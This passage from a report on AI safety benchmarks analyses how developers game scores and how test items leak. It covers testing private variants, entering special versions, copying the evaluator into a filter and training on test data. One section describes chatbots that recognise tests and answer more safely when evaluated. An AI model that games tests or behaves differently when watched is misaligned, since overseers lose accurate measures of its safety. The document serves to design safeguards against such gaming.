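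*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how developers used this freedom. The researchers combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find private variants, they also collected about 5,800 contests from early 2025. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

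"The Leaderboard Illusion" counts the private variants Meta tested, but the researchers couldn't see the variants' scores, so the count doesn't show how much Meta gained. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. To estimate what a developer could gain, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

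LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, because with a margin of about 21 points on each score, two identical entries would differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise, since it would publish the 1069 and readers would never learn of the 1052.

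LMArena also argued that its policy was fair because any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. But this doesn't give developers an equal opportunity, since a university group with one model has nothing to choose between. The simulations in the study are weaker evidence than the experiment, because Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

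### How much luck can lower a score

The same effect occurs in a safety test, where the best score is the lowest. Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a chatbot, and each has a true violation rate of 5%. The developer tests every variant on 1,200 items, the size of AILuminate's demonstration test. On average a variant gives 60 unsafe answers, but the count varies by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

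√(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,200) ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 percentage points.

If the 27 errors are independent, the lowest score will on average be about two standard errors below the true rate:

5% − 2.0 × 0.63% ≈ 3.7%.

The developer can then publish a result with about 45 unsafe answers instead of 60, for a variant that is no safer than the rest. If AILuminate's reference system gave unsafe answers 3.2% of the time, the developer's reported rate would fall from about 1.6 times the reference rate to about 1.2 times, and the grade would rise from Fair to Good.

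The errors are rarely independent when every variant answers the same items. If those items happen to be easy, all 27 variants look better than they are. Variants of one model also tend to fail on the same items, because they share most of their training. Errors shared by all the variants raise or lower their scores together, so the developer gains nothing from these errors by picking the highest score. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the selection effect is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

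| Equally good variants tested | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 27 | 3.7% | 4.4% |

On Arena, different users give each variant different prompts, so the variants' errors are probably closer to independent than they would be on a fixed hidden set. Picking the best-scoring variant therefore inflates the score less on a safety test with fixed items, though the error that the variants share remains in every score. Variants also differ in quality, so the best score may partly reflect a better model.

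A larger test reduces the effect too. With 12,000 items, the standard error is 0.2 points and the best of 27 independent scores would be about 4.6%. But AILuminate also grades each hazard category on 1,000 items, and luck can affect those grades about as much as the score in the example.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score, let no developer withdraw one, and limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants at a time, such as three. Based on the table, a cap of three would probably remove more than half, but not all, of the selection effect from 27 variants. Publishing every score matters more, because readers could then see that a score of 3.7% was the best of 27 results averaging 5%.

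Another solution is to choose the winner on one set of items and score it on another. The variant that scored 3.7% by luck would, on average, score 5% on fresh items. AILuminate already allows this approach because half its items are for practice and half are for the official test. A developer can try all 27 variants on the practice items, pick one and take the official test once, and the choice does not bias the official score. The bias returns if the developer can also enter the runner-up and publish whichever result it prefers.

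### Entering a special version

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version had already come second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had tuned that version to appeal to human voters, and it wrote expressive answers full of emojis, unlike the version people could download. The downloadable version did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when Arena tested it.

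Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. LMArena complained that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review and promised to update its rules.

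Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, later told an interviewer that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Branford and Kraft treat this as an admission of manipulation. LeCun's comment is a single remark by someone who had since left the company, but it fits what happened on Arena.

The current policy, from 30 April 2026, leaves less room for interpretation. Before Arena publishes a score for an unreleased model, the developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it intends to release. The model must become public within two weeks of the score. If it doesn't, or if the public version differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version. The main weakness is that news reports may have repeated the original score for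 days by the time Arena discovers a difference.

AILuminate similarly bars a developer that advertises a grade from selling a system with different model weights, standing instructions or safety features from the one MLCommons tested. Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons may ask developers for periodic declarations, and that violations, even accidental ones, can lead to a public correction, loss of the right to use the trademark or a permanent ban. A permanent ban for an accident is so harsh that MLCommons might hesitate to impose it, particularly on a sponsor. Arena's penalty is milder and easier to apply, since the developer can return as soon as the public version has gone through the normal test.

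A testing body shouldn't rely on declarations alone. It can also buy ordinary access to the released product, through an account the developer can't recognise, and repeat the test. Suppose a chatbot scored 5% before release and the public version scores 7%, each on 1,200 items. The standard error of the difference is about one percentage point, so a two-point gap is suspicious but could still be chance. With 12,000 items each, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence that something had changed. The developer may have updated the product for an unrelated reason, so the gap wouldn't prove bad faith, but the old grade would no longer apply.

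### Copying the evaluator

Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 10% of 12,000 items, and the evaluator misses one unsafe answer in six. The developer installs an exact copy of the evaluator as a filter, which blocks 1,000 of the 1,200 unsafe answers. The other 200 reach the user, but the evaluator misses them again during the test, so the official rate of unsafe answers is zero.

The filter makes this invented product much safer, so installing it isn't wholly dishonest. But the score becomes false because the test can no longer detect the remaining failures. People reading a random sample of 600 answers could expect to find about ten unsafe ones where the evaluator reported none. This is a good reason to have people check answers from every official run, especially when the score is close to zero. MLCommons reported in its questionnaire that it uses a backup evaluator and has people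 check a sample of answers.

Keeping the evaluator secret offers less protection than it seems to. MLCommons says developers can see how individual prompts are classified in a practice test. If that includes the online version, a single run gives a developer up to 12,000 verdicts from the secret evaluator. After a few runs with different variants, the developer could train a reasonable imitation of the evaluator. MLCommons could ban developers from using the verdicts to train filters, but would struggle to enforce this. It would do better to cap the online runs and show the secret evaluator's verdict for only a small sample of answers. Developers would lose some useful information, but they could still use open evaluators offline to investigate most failures.

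A related rule discourages any technique that raises the score more than it improves safety. For example, a developer may not look up the topics in AILuminate's hazard categories and tune its chatbot to refuse questions about them. The aim is sensible, but it is hard to define which training breaks the rule. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to make nerve gas, and a developer that uses the published definition of that hazard to train it to do so is using the standard as intended. The problem arises when the chatbot also refuses to discuss the history of chemical weapons, which AILuminate's score doesn't measure. Adding harmless questions on the same topics would give MLCommons evidence it could use to enforce the rule.

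### Learning from repeated feedback

Singh and colleagues also measured how much developers can gain from training on a test's data. They trained models on mixtures with different shares of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. Increasing the share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models had learned to please Arena's users but improved little on other tasks. Developers that test many variants get more of this data, because each variant receives its own stream of prompts.

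Scores alone can mislead even an honest developer. Suppose a developer changes a filter, runs the test and keeps the change if the score improves. Some changes will seem to help only by chance, and after 50 rounds the product will contain many changes that suit the test's items but do nothing for users.

The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a defence for machine-learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). The organiser first sets a margin. The first submission receives its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. A later submission receives a new score only if it beats the best score reported so far by more than the margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats that best score. A developer that makes a useless change then usually learns only that it made no large improvement, which does not help it choose its next change.

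Blum and Hardt proved that, with k submissions and n test items, the reported best score differs from the true one by at most an amount on the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3). On a leaderboard that shows exact scores, someone who uses each score to plan the next submission can produce an error on the order of √(k ÷ n). A hundredfold increase in submissions multiplies that error by ten but barely raises Blum and Hardt's limit.

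The right margin depends on the size of the test. Suppose the same 27 equally good variants have independent errors, and the first scores exactly 5%. With a margin of one percentage point, the chance that at least one of the other 26 earns a better score by luck is still about three in four. With a margin of two points, it falls below 2%, but the Ladder also hides most real improvements of up to two points. A test with 12,000 items could get similar protection from a margin of about 0.6 points. The Ladder also doesn't correct a lucky first score, which stays on the board until another score beats it by the margin.

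Reporting only a grade is a simpler way to limit feedback. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A grade with five levels carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, and less if some grades are more common than others. An exact count of violating answers out of 12,000 could carry up to 13.6 bits. After one graded run, a developer can respond in at most five ways, one for each possible grade. After two runs there are 25 possible sequences of grades, which in the worst case could allow about as much selection as testing 25 variants. Coarse grades therefore slow down how quickly developers learn about the test, but the body still has to limit the number of runs.

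AILuminate gives an overall grade and one for each of 12 hazards, so a report could carry up to 30 bits of information. The hazard grades are useful to buyers, since a school cares more about self-harm than about defamation. MLCommons could publish the hazard grades once, for the released product, and give the developer of an unreleased system only the overall grade.

Developers can exploit coarse grades by rerunning the test and keeping the best result. If a chatbot's true rate is exactly on the boundary between Fair and Good, and errors are independent between runs, each run has about a 50% chance of earning a Good, so a developer that can try three times has about an 87.5% chance of getting one.

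### Rules for an official run

MLCommons already has some of the necessary rules. It doesn't run official tests on demand, so staff can turn away a developer that asks too often. It also requires every system to be tested on all 12 hazard categories, so a developer can't leave out one where its system does badly. However, MLCommons recorded in its questionnaire that it had not adopted a "very limited number of evaluations" per developer. A published cap would treat all developers the same and spare staff an argument with a sponsor.

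Requiring developers to register entries in advance makes a cap enforceable. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results, so that others can notice if the results of an unfavourable trial are never published. An AI developer could similarly register the exact version it is entering, along with the standing instructions, the filters, the settings that affect answers and the planned release date. The body would number each entry and list it publicly once the product is on sale, or after six months if the developer has not released it by then, so that others could see if any results were missing.

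The developer could also register a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model file that will change if the file does. Wohnig and colleagues propose hashes for test items and answers, so that a tester can't alter them afterwards. A hash of the model would settle later disputes about which version the developer had entered. It wouldn't prove that this version answered the test, since the developer normally runs the model on its own computers. Proving that would require a secure environment like the one Trask and colleagues tried out with a Google model.

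Suppose the body allows one official run for each registered version and three versions every six months. A strict cap could be unfair to a developer that gets a Poor grade, repairs the fault within a week and has no runs left. The body could allow an extra run on fresh items and show both grades with their dates. The developer would get credit for the repair, and buyers would know it was needed. If the body repeats a run of the same version because of a technical fault or a borderline result, it should average the valid runs instead of letting anyone choose between them.

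Advance notice lets a developer fix a broken connection or a misconfigured filter before the test, but it also gives the developer time to prepare a special version for the test. When MLCommons announced its policy on which systems to include in AILuminate, it said it wanted to give developers notice and a practice test while keeping coverage broad and current. A body can reduce the risk of special versions by giving notice before a product's first test but not before the repeat test after release.

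### Who may withhold a result

A developer that can suppress a bad grade can still publish the best of many attempts, however little information each one reveals. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* tightly control which results a developer may publish. A developer may advertise only an official grade that MLCommons has published itself, and it must state the language, the test version, the system and the date on which it looked up the grade. It may not publish practice results at all.

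MLCommons is more lenient about MLPerf, its test of computing speed. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* allow companies to publish results that MLCommons hasn't reviewed if they disclose that the results are unverified. A stricter rule makes sense for AILuminate, because a developer could train on the practice set and then boast about its practice score. But the ban covers everyone, so a researcher who runs the practice test on a popular chatbot and finds that it encourages self-harm may not publish that result either. MLCommons could let people publish clearly labeled unofficial results for products in which they have no financial interest.

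The terms do less to ensure that bad official results are published. In its FAQ, MLCommons says that results "can be" published after an official test, but doesn't promise that they will be. For version 1.0, it chose developers of wide public interest and agreed with them on which models to include. Sponsors could choose whether to appear in the public results, so one that expected a Poor grade could presumably decline. For tests still in development, MLCommons removes system names from its reports. That is fair while the test may contain serious faults, but the names should appear once the test is finished.

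MLCommons could easily make a firmer promise to publish its grades. It can publish a grade from a fixed test without revealing anything confidential, so developers have little reason to demand redactions. Once an official run has started, MLCommons should publish the grade whether or not the developer likes it, unless MLCommons itself finds a fault in the test. But some redaction is unavoidable when an outside assessor studies unreleased models and internal documents.

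Delaying a report can be almost as useful to a developer as vetoing it. If the report arrives four months late and the developer has replaced the model by then, few people will read it. A body could therefore limit any delay to 30 days, disclose that a test took place, and state how much text the developer removed and on what grounds. Developers haven't agreed on such terms among themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's long account of its members' practices in outside assessments covers expertise, access and security, but sets no rule on who may publish the results.

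### When the model recognises the test

All these rules govern the developer's conduct, and they rely on a given version of a model behaving the same way in a test as it does with the public. A model that can distinguish a test from public use may behave differently, even if its developer has followed every rule.

Many safety items are easy to recognise as tests, because few real users ask outright for a nerve gas recipe, and fewer still ask thousands of hazardous questions in a row. Checking the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion isn't dependable, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

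To check whether a chatbot answers more safely when it recognises a test, a testing body can write each item twice, once in the test's usual style and once as an ordinary user might put it, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. Suppose the chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of 1,000 items in the first style and 6% in the second. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. The chatbot might have recognised the first style as a test, or the danger might have been harder to detect in the second. To help separate these explanations, the body could ask people to rate how obvious the danger is in each version, then compare only the pairs with equal ratings. A comparison with real conversations would be better, but the developer usually has the only copies.

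## Keeping test items confidential

Limits on official runs achieve little if developers have already seen the hidden items. A testing body also has reason to keep test material secret when it could help people do harm. The body has to separate this reason from the need to protect scores, because the two lead to different rules about who may see the material and for how long.

### Gaming and dangerous knowledge

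The standards body keeps the bakery question secret only to prevent gaming. The question is harmless, so the body could publish it the day the test stops using it. But a method that gets nerve gas instructions out of a chatbot is secret because it is dangerous, and it may still be dangerous years after it is dropped from the test.

The standards body has to keep hidden test items from the developer above all, to prevent it from gaming the test. But if a tester finds a dangerous weakness in a chatbot, the developer should be among the first to hear about it, because it can fix the chatbot.

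ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, argues for selective disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post in a series by an international network of government testing bodies. The ministry wants evaluators to publish as much as they can but withhold dangerous datasets, attack methods and test sets at risk of contamination. The public would get enough information to understand a result, governments and other trusted bodies could see more sensitive material, and developers could learn the details of weaknesses in their own systems. Telling developers about attack methods is sensible, but showing them the hidden test items would ruin the test.

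Sometimes both concerns apply to the same item. Suppose a hidden item gets a chatbot to give usable instructions for making a poison. The body should send the developer the item and the chatbot's answer, then remove the item from the test. Losing one item out of 12,000 would barely weaken the test, while withholding it would leave the public at risk.

In a test like AILuminate, the answers are often more dangerous than the items. A prompt that only asks for a nerve gas recipe contains no dangerous information, but a chatbot that fails 3% of the 1,000 weapons items produces 30 violating answers, some of which may contain instructions that work. The log of a test run may therefore need stricter protection than the hidden set. In tests written by specialists, however, the questions and reference answers can themselves explain how to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. For such tests,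 ISED suggests publishing how the evaluators made and checked the dataset, possibly with some synthetic examples.

### What to publish at each layer

In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content is the prompts, any answer key and the scoring rules. The design is what the test's makers want to measure and their evidence that the test measures it.

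The SAT, an American college admissions exam, is one model. The College Board keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies that compare candidates' scores with their later college grades. A safety testing body could similarly check whether systems with better test scores also give fewer harmful answers in ordinary use, although it would need the developers' records.

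The division between content and design is less clear for scoring. Truong and colleagues want scoring thresholds hidden, but they also want the public to know how a test's makers derive the scores. They argue that Arena's fixed, public ranking formula encouraged developers to optimise for it. They also cite a 2018 economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer can do better by not revealing how much each task counts towards a worker's pay, because the worker then has to spread their effort across all the tasks. Similarly, a developer that knew self-harm counted for half of a safety score might neglect defamation.

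That result depends on the worker disliking risk and knowing more than the employer about which tasks come easily. Hiding the formula also has a drawback that the model omits, since a school can't use a grade of Good without knowing what it means. AILuminate grades each hazard separately, so a developer that neglects defamation gets a poor grade for it. A safety testing body should therefore publish its grading formula and hide only the parts of the evaluator that a developer could copy.

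| Layer | Who should see it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard definitions | Everyone | People can't object to a rule they can't read |
| Method, grading formula and margins of error | Everyone | Readers need them to interpret a grade |
| Sample items | Everyone | They show what the test asks |
| Practice set | Developers and researchers who request it | Developers need to find and fix faults |
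| Hidden items | A few staff and authorised auditors | Developers could train on them |
| Reserve items | Even fewer staff | They have to replace hidden items that leak |
| Evaluator's error rates | Everyone | They show how far to trust a score |
| Evaluator's models and thresholds | A few staff and authorised auditors | Developers could copy them into a filter |
| Systems' answers | Staff and auditors, with dangerous ones also going to the developer | They can reveal the items or contain instructions |

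Publishing a chatbot's answers to confidential test items can reveal the items, because chatbots often repeat the question. For example, a refusal that begins "I can't tell you whether to put $8,000 into your cousin's bakery" reveals most of the prompt. The standards body could instead publish a few answers to sample items.

A standards body can publish margins of error without revealing any test items, so it has no excuse for omitting them. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better. ISED also asks evaluators to publish the purpose of the test, the exact version and settings of the system, and any conflict of interest, all of which they can do while keeping every item hidden.

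The 1,200 sample prompts that MLCommons has released make up 5% of AILuminate's 24,000. ISED argues that a body has to withhold a large proportion of its items, because a developer can use even a small sample to generate many similar prompts for training. But the sample can also help to detect training on the test. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers to 2% of the 1,200 published prompts and 5% of the 12,000 hidden ones. The standard error of the difference is

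√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 1,200 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 12,000) ≈ 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points.

A gap of three points would almost never occur by chance. If the body picked the published prompts at random from the same pool, the most likely explanation is that the chatbot was trained on them.

Some researchers favour publishing everything. Stanford's HELM, a broad set of tests for language models, releases nearly all its prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring software, so anyone can repeat the work and find mistakes. It withholds some medical items to protect patients. Truong and colleagues admire this openness but warn that models can memorise the test. They mention an informal check in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones. Full openness is reasonable for a research tool that nobody uses to approve products, but companies have a much stronger motive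 to train on the items when they advertise their grades.

### How hidden items get out

The people who write a test item are the first to see it. MLCommons' three main suppliers each wrote about 8,000 of the 24,000 prompts. MLCommons split the pool at random, so suppliers can't tell which of their prompts are hidden, but about 4,000 from each supplier are, spread across every hazard. A developer that obtained one supplier's files would therefore have about a third of the hidden set.

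Suppliers can also leak items through their tools. Ghosh and colleagues report that suppliers had to record whether a language model had written or translated any part of a prompt, and that MLCommons allowed machine translation for the French, Hindi and Chinese versions. If a supplier used a commercial translation service, its owner received the text. Ghosh and colleagues also used GPT-4 to label clusters of similar prompts for a chart. If they included hidden prompts, those went to OpenAI, whose chatbots the test might later grade. A standards body should require suppliers and its own researchers to use only models that run on their own computers.

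Staff may have access to the whole hidden set. They could sell it or just as easily leak part of it by accident, for example by pasting a few items into a chatbot to correct the spelling. There seems to be no public record of staff leaking AI safety items, though such a leak would be hard to notice. Volunteers who check the items can leak them in the same ways. MLCommons trained its evaluator on answers that people had labelled, and it collected those answers using the practice set so that fewer people needed to see the hidden prompts.

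Test items are most exposed during testing. A proprietary model normally runs on its developer's servers, so the tester has to send it every item in readable form. A single official AILuminate test gives the developer's server an exact copy of all 12,000 items, and the server receives them again whenever MLCommons tests another of the developer's models.

Safety test items may be more likely than mathematics problems to end up in training data. Developers monitor prompts for misuse, and their monitoring should flag a test item that asks for nerve gas instructions. If a developer stores flagged prompts and later uses them to train safer models, it contaminates the test unintentionally.

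Scale AI excludes models from SEAL, its set of private leaderboards, if their developers may have seen the prompts through an earlier test. If Scale applied that rule strictly, each developer could enter only once before Scale had to replace the items. Testing an open-weight model doesn't reveal the items to its developer, because the tester can download the model and run it on its own computers.

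### Non-disclosure and no-logging agreements

A non-disclosure agreement is the cheapest protection. The AILuminate suppliers wrote their prompts under what Trask and colleagues describe as strict rules on non-disclosure and on where the text could come from. MLCommons owns the prompts, and its contracts forbid suppliers from licensing them to multiple customers. Without that term, a supplier could innocently sell the same prompts to a developer as training data.

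Such agreements work best on companies that want more orders. They do little to stop an employee who leaks items anonymously, and they can't make leaked items secret again. The body also has to discover the leak and trace its source. It could put a different canary (unique marker text) in each supplier's, tester's and auditor's copy. If a later model reproduced one, the body would know which copy had leaked.

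Under a no-logging agreement, the developer promises not to store test prompts on its servers or use them for training. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such agreements have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues warn that prompts could still enter training data by accident.

The tester can't check whether a developer keeps its promise not to keep copies of the test prompts. A prompt may pass through a misuse monitor, an error report and a backup before anyone deletes it, so a developer could believe it had switched off logging while one of these kept a copy. One possible remedy listed in the AILuminate questionnaire on ways the test could fail is to ask a developer's engineers to confirm that they won't record the prompts. This counts only if the engineers at every developer confirm it. A better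 agreement would also list the systems that handle the prompts, set a date for deleting any copies and let an outside auditor inspect the settings, though the audit would cover only the systems the developer disclosed.

### NIST's sequestered tests

In sequestered testing, the developer gives its model to a tester, which runs it where the developer can't obtain the test items. NIST has long tested face recognition software this way. In its 2006 test, it ran every company's software on the same secret data under the same conditions. Truong and colleagues note that NIST often keeps its test data secret even after an evaluation has ended. NIST publishes detailed results, including error rates and differences between demographic groups.

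NIST (2026) extended this approach to general AI models in July with the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. Any organisation that accepts the participation agreement and the evaluation rules can ask to join.

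The first three tests concern image analysis, not AI safety, so a high score on them does not show whether a model would encourage self-harm. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes a test with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on checking variations in the human genome. The third has 3,000 trials on "public safety", which here means recognising emergencies in images.

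NIST's rules on results are stricter than MLCommons'. NIST publishes the results of all submitted systems and names the organisations that submitted them, so a developer can't enter ten models and reveal only the best. Under NIST's (2026) road map for the programme, the results will include measures of uncertainty, and NIST will test models in the order it receives them, as capacity allows. But participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away.

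The programme started with results from one example model, and in its first phase NIST will accept only a "very limited number" of additional tests and models. NIST plans to expand the programme over three further phases and eventually run hundreds of tests.

A safety testing body could become a data provider for NIST's AI evaluation programme. AILuminate's current hidden set might not qualify, because developers' servers have already received it, but part of the reserve set probably would. The body should first ask about security. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive but unclassified material. But the programme's road map lists sufficient security for such information as an eventual aim, so it isn't clear which safeguards are already in place. Items based on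 classified weapons research would need a different facility.

Developers may be even more cautious, since sequestered testing protects the test items by requiring developers to hand over their models. A leading model's weights are worth far more than a set of prompts, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its usual safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark. NIST may therefore find it easy to obtain open-weight and university models for testing but hard to obtain the proprietary systems that most people use.

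### How secure hardware hides both sides' secrets

Secure hardware could let a tester keep its test items secret without asking the developer to reveal its model. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a normal computer has to decrypt the data to use it, and whoever controls the computer can then read it. In a secure enclave, the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program is using it. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an enclave for AI also needs restricted inputs and outputs, so that data can't leave by an unapproved route, and attestation, which proves to a remote user what software the enclave is running.

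Attestation begins in the chip factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that lets anyone check the signature. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. The chip signs a report of these hashes, and the user compares them with the expected values and withholds their data if any are wrong. The report must also include a new random number supplied by the user, so that a dishonest host can't send an old report.

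The expected hashes are useful only if users know which software they represent. Ideally, the software's source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. An outside expert can then read the code, compile it and confirm that the enclave is running that program and nothing else.

This protects one customer from the company that owns the computer, but a test involves two parties who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the solution with a classic puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Both read a short program that accepts two bank balances and outputs only the name of the richer person. They use attestation to confirm that the enclave is running that program, then enter their balances.

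An AI test is harder because the parties may not want to show each other all their code. The developer's software for running the model contains trade secrets, and the tester's grading software may too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each party hide sections of its code if a checking tool confirms that those sections use only operations from an approved list. For example, hidden code can add or multiply tables of numbers but can't open a network connection. The tester can then approve the developer's hidden code without reading it, because that code can't send the prompts to the developer.

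### The double-blind test of a Gemini model

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced what they called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. Google provided Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, MLCommons provided the prompts, and AVERI, the nonprofit that promotes independent AI audits, acted as the tester. Another nonprofit, OpenMined, provided PySyft, the software that handled the code and the approvals. The test followed these steps:

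1. AVERI received prompts from the AILuminate reserve set, which no model had ever processed. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
2. The partners started an enclave on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, a chip for running AI models. Under the PySyft procedure, the party that hosts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers.
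3. Each side asked the enclave for an attestation report and checked it.
4. Each side submitted its code and reviewed the other's. The enclave would run nothing until both had approved.
5. Google sent in the model's weights, and AVERI sent in the encrypted prompts.
6. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI decrypted the answers, and its staff judged them.

Google did not see the prompts or answers, and AVERI did not see the model's weights. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then separately tested the same model with its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

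In 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used PySyft in a similar way, but only with public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released years before, and the test data consisted of five rows from a public biology dataset. That trial showed that the software worked. The 2026 pilot went much further because both sides risked exposing confidential material, and Google's lawyers and security staff had to accept that risk.

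### What the pilot left unproven

The approved list was supposed to guarantee that hidden code couldn't send the prompts to Google, but the partners didn't fully achieve this. Doing so would have required Google to rebuild the software that runs Gemini from publicly available components, which the partners considered too much work for the project. Some proprietary code therefore stayed in the enclave, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect this code or restrict it to approved operations. The enclave's other restrictions still offered some protection, but AVERI had to trust Google about that code.

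Google also had too many roles. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against the user. That is usually a safe assumption because a cloud company has little reason to steal one customer's data for another, but here Google also owned the model and was the party AVERI wanted to hide the prompts from. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact operating system files because Google uses private keys to build them. Nothing suggests that Google cheated, but a skeptic would have to rely partly on Google's word.

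Who controls the building also matters. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, points out that the makers of this kind of hardware have accepted weaker protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed. If the developer owns the data centre, its staff are best placed to attempt such an attack. Moving the enclave to the tester's building would protect the prompts but put the weights at greater risk. A neutral host, such as NIST or a cloud company that doesn't compete with the developer, would be better for both sides.

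The model was also small compared with leading systems. Google describes Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest of its Gemini 2.5 models, and it fitted on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter needs 2,000 gigabytes, or at least 25 such chips. The enclave would then have to cover several machines and encrypt the connections between them, which Trask and colleagues plan to try next.

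The partners published no score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The public therefore learned that the method works but not how safely Gemini behaved. Publishing the number of violating answers would not have exposed any prompts. Some privacy may be justified for a first trial, but if developers can keep later results to themselves, the public will gain little from the extra security.

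The computing itself was a minor burden. Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the slowdown at under 5%. The cryptography survey puts it at under 7% for a small language model and close to zero for a much larger one. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, which could limit how often anyone repeats such a test. If a review took six weeks and a developer made monthly changes to the software that runs its model, the approved version would always be out of date. Standard contracts and a stable, shared set of components would help more than faster chips.

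Much of the evidence comes from organisations with an interest in the method's success. Half of the technical report's 30 authors work for Google, which sells the cloud service, and others work for OpenMined, which makes PySyft and once received funding from Google. AVERI took no payment for the test and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. These ties don't make the account wrong, and Trask and colleagues are open about the technical gaps. Still, the evidence would be more convincing if an independent security team had tried to extract the prompts and failed.

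A double-blind test also makes failures harder to fix, because a developer that sees neither the prompts nor the answers knows only what the tester reports. The tester can write new prompts that reveal the same weakness and give those to the developer. The tester should make an exception to confidentiality when an answer poses an immediate danger, as in the poison example.

### Choosing protection for different items

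Most AILuminate items don't need an enclave. A no-logging agreement is probably adequate for sending ordinary items, such as the bakery question, to a proprietary chatbot. If some leak, the body has to pay for replacements.

Secure hardware makes more sense for items that a government could never send to a company, such as questions based on secret knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks. Isaac and colleagues expect it to matter most for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies. Developers may also become easier to persuade to cooperate. MINT Research notes that an Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. The law requires audits of compliance rather than double-blind tests, but auditors will need safe ways to examine proprietary systems.

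A body could also occasionally use an enclave to check whether its cheaper protections are working, by testing a chatbot on 1,000 hidden items in the usual way and on 1,000 equally difficult reserve items inside the enclave. If the chatbot gave unsafe answers to 3% of the hidden items and 7% of the reserve items, its developer had probably trained it on the hidden items, deliberately or not. The standard error of that difference is about one percentage point, so the check would reveal a large leak but could easily miss one that lowered the unsafe rate by only one point.

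## Replacing test items over time

A hidden test set becomes less useful even if nobody leaks it, so a testing body has to decide when to replace items, how many to buy, and how to compare this year's scores with last year's.

### How items wear out

A leak can make a test item invalid immediately. Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers, one of whom considered a prompt valid only until its author shared it with anyone. He also gave each dataset he published an estimated expiry date. Few testing bodies could reject every prompt that has been shared, since every test of a proprietary chatbot sends the prompts to its developer's servers.

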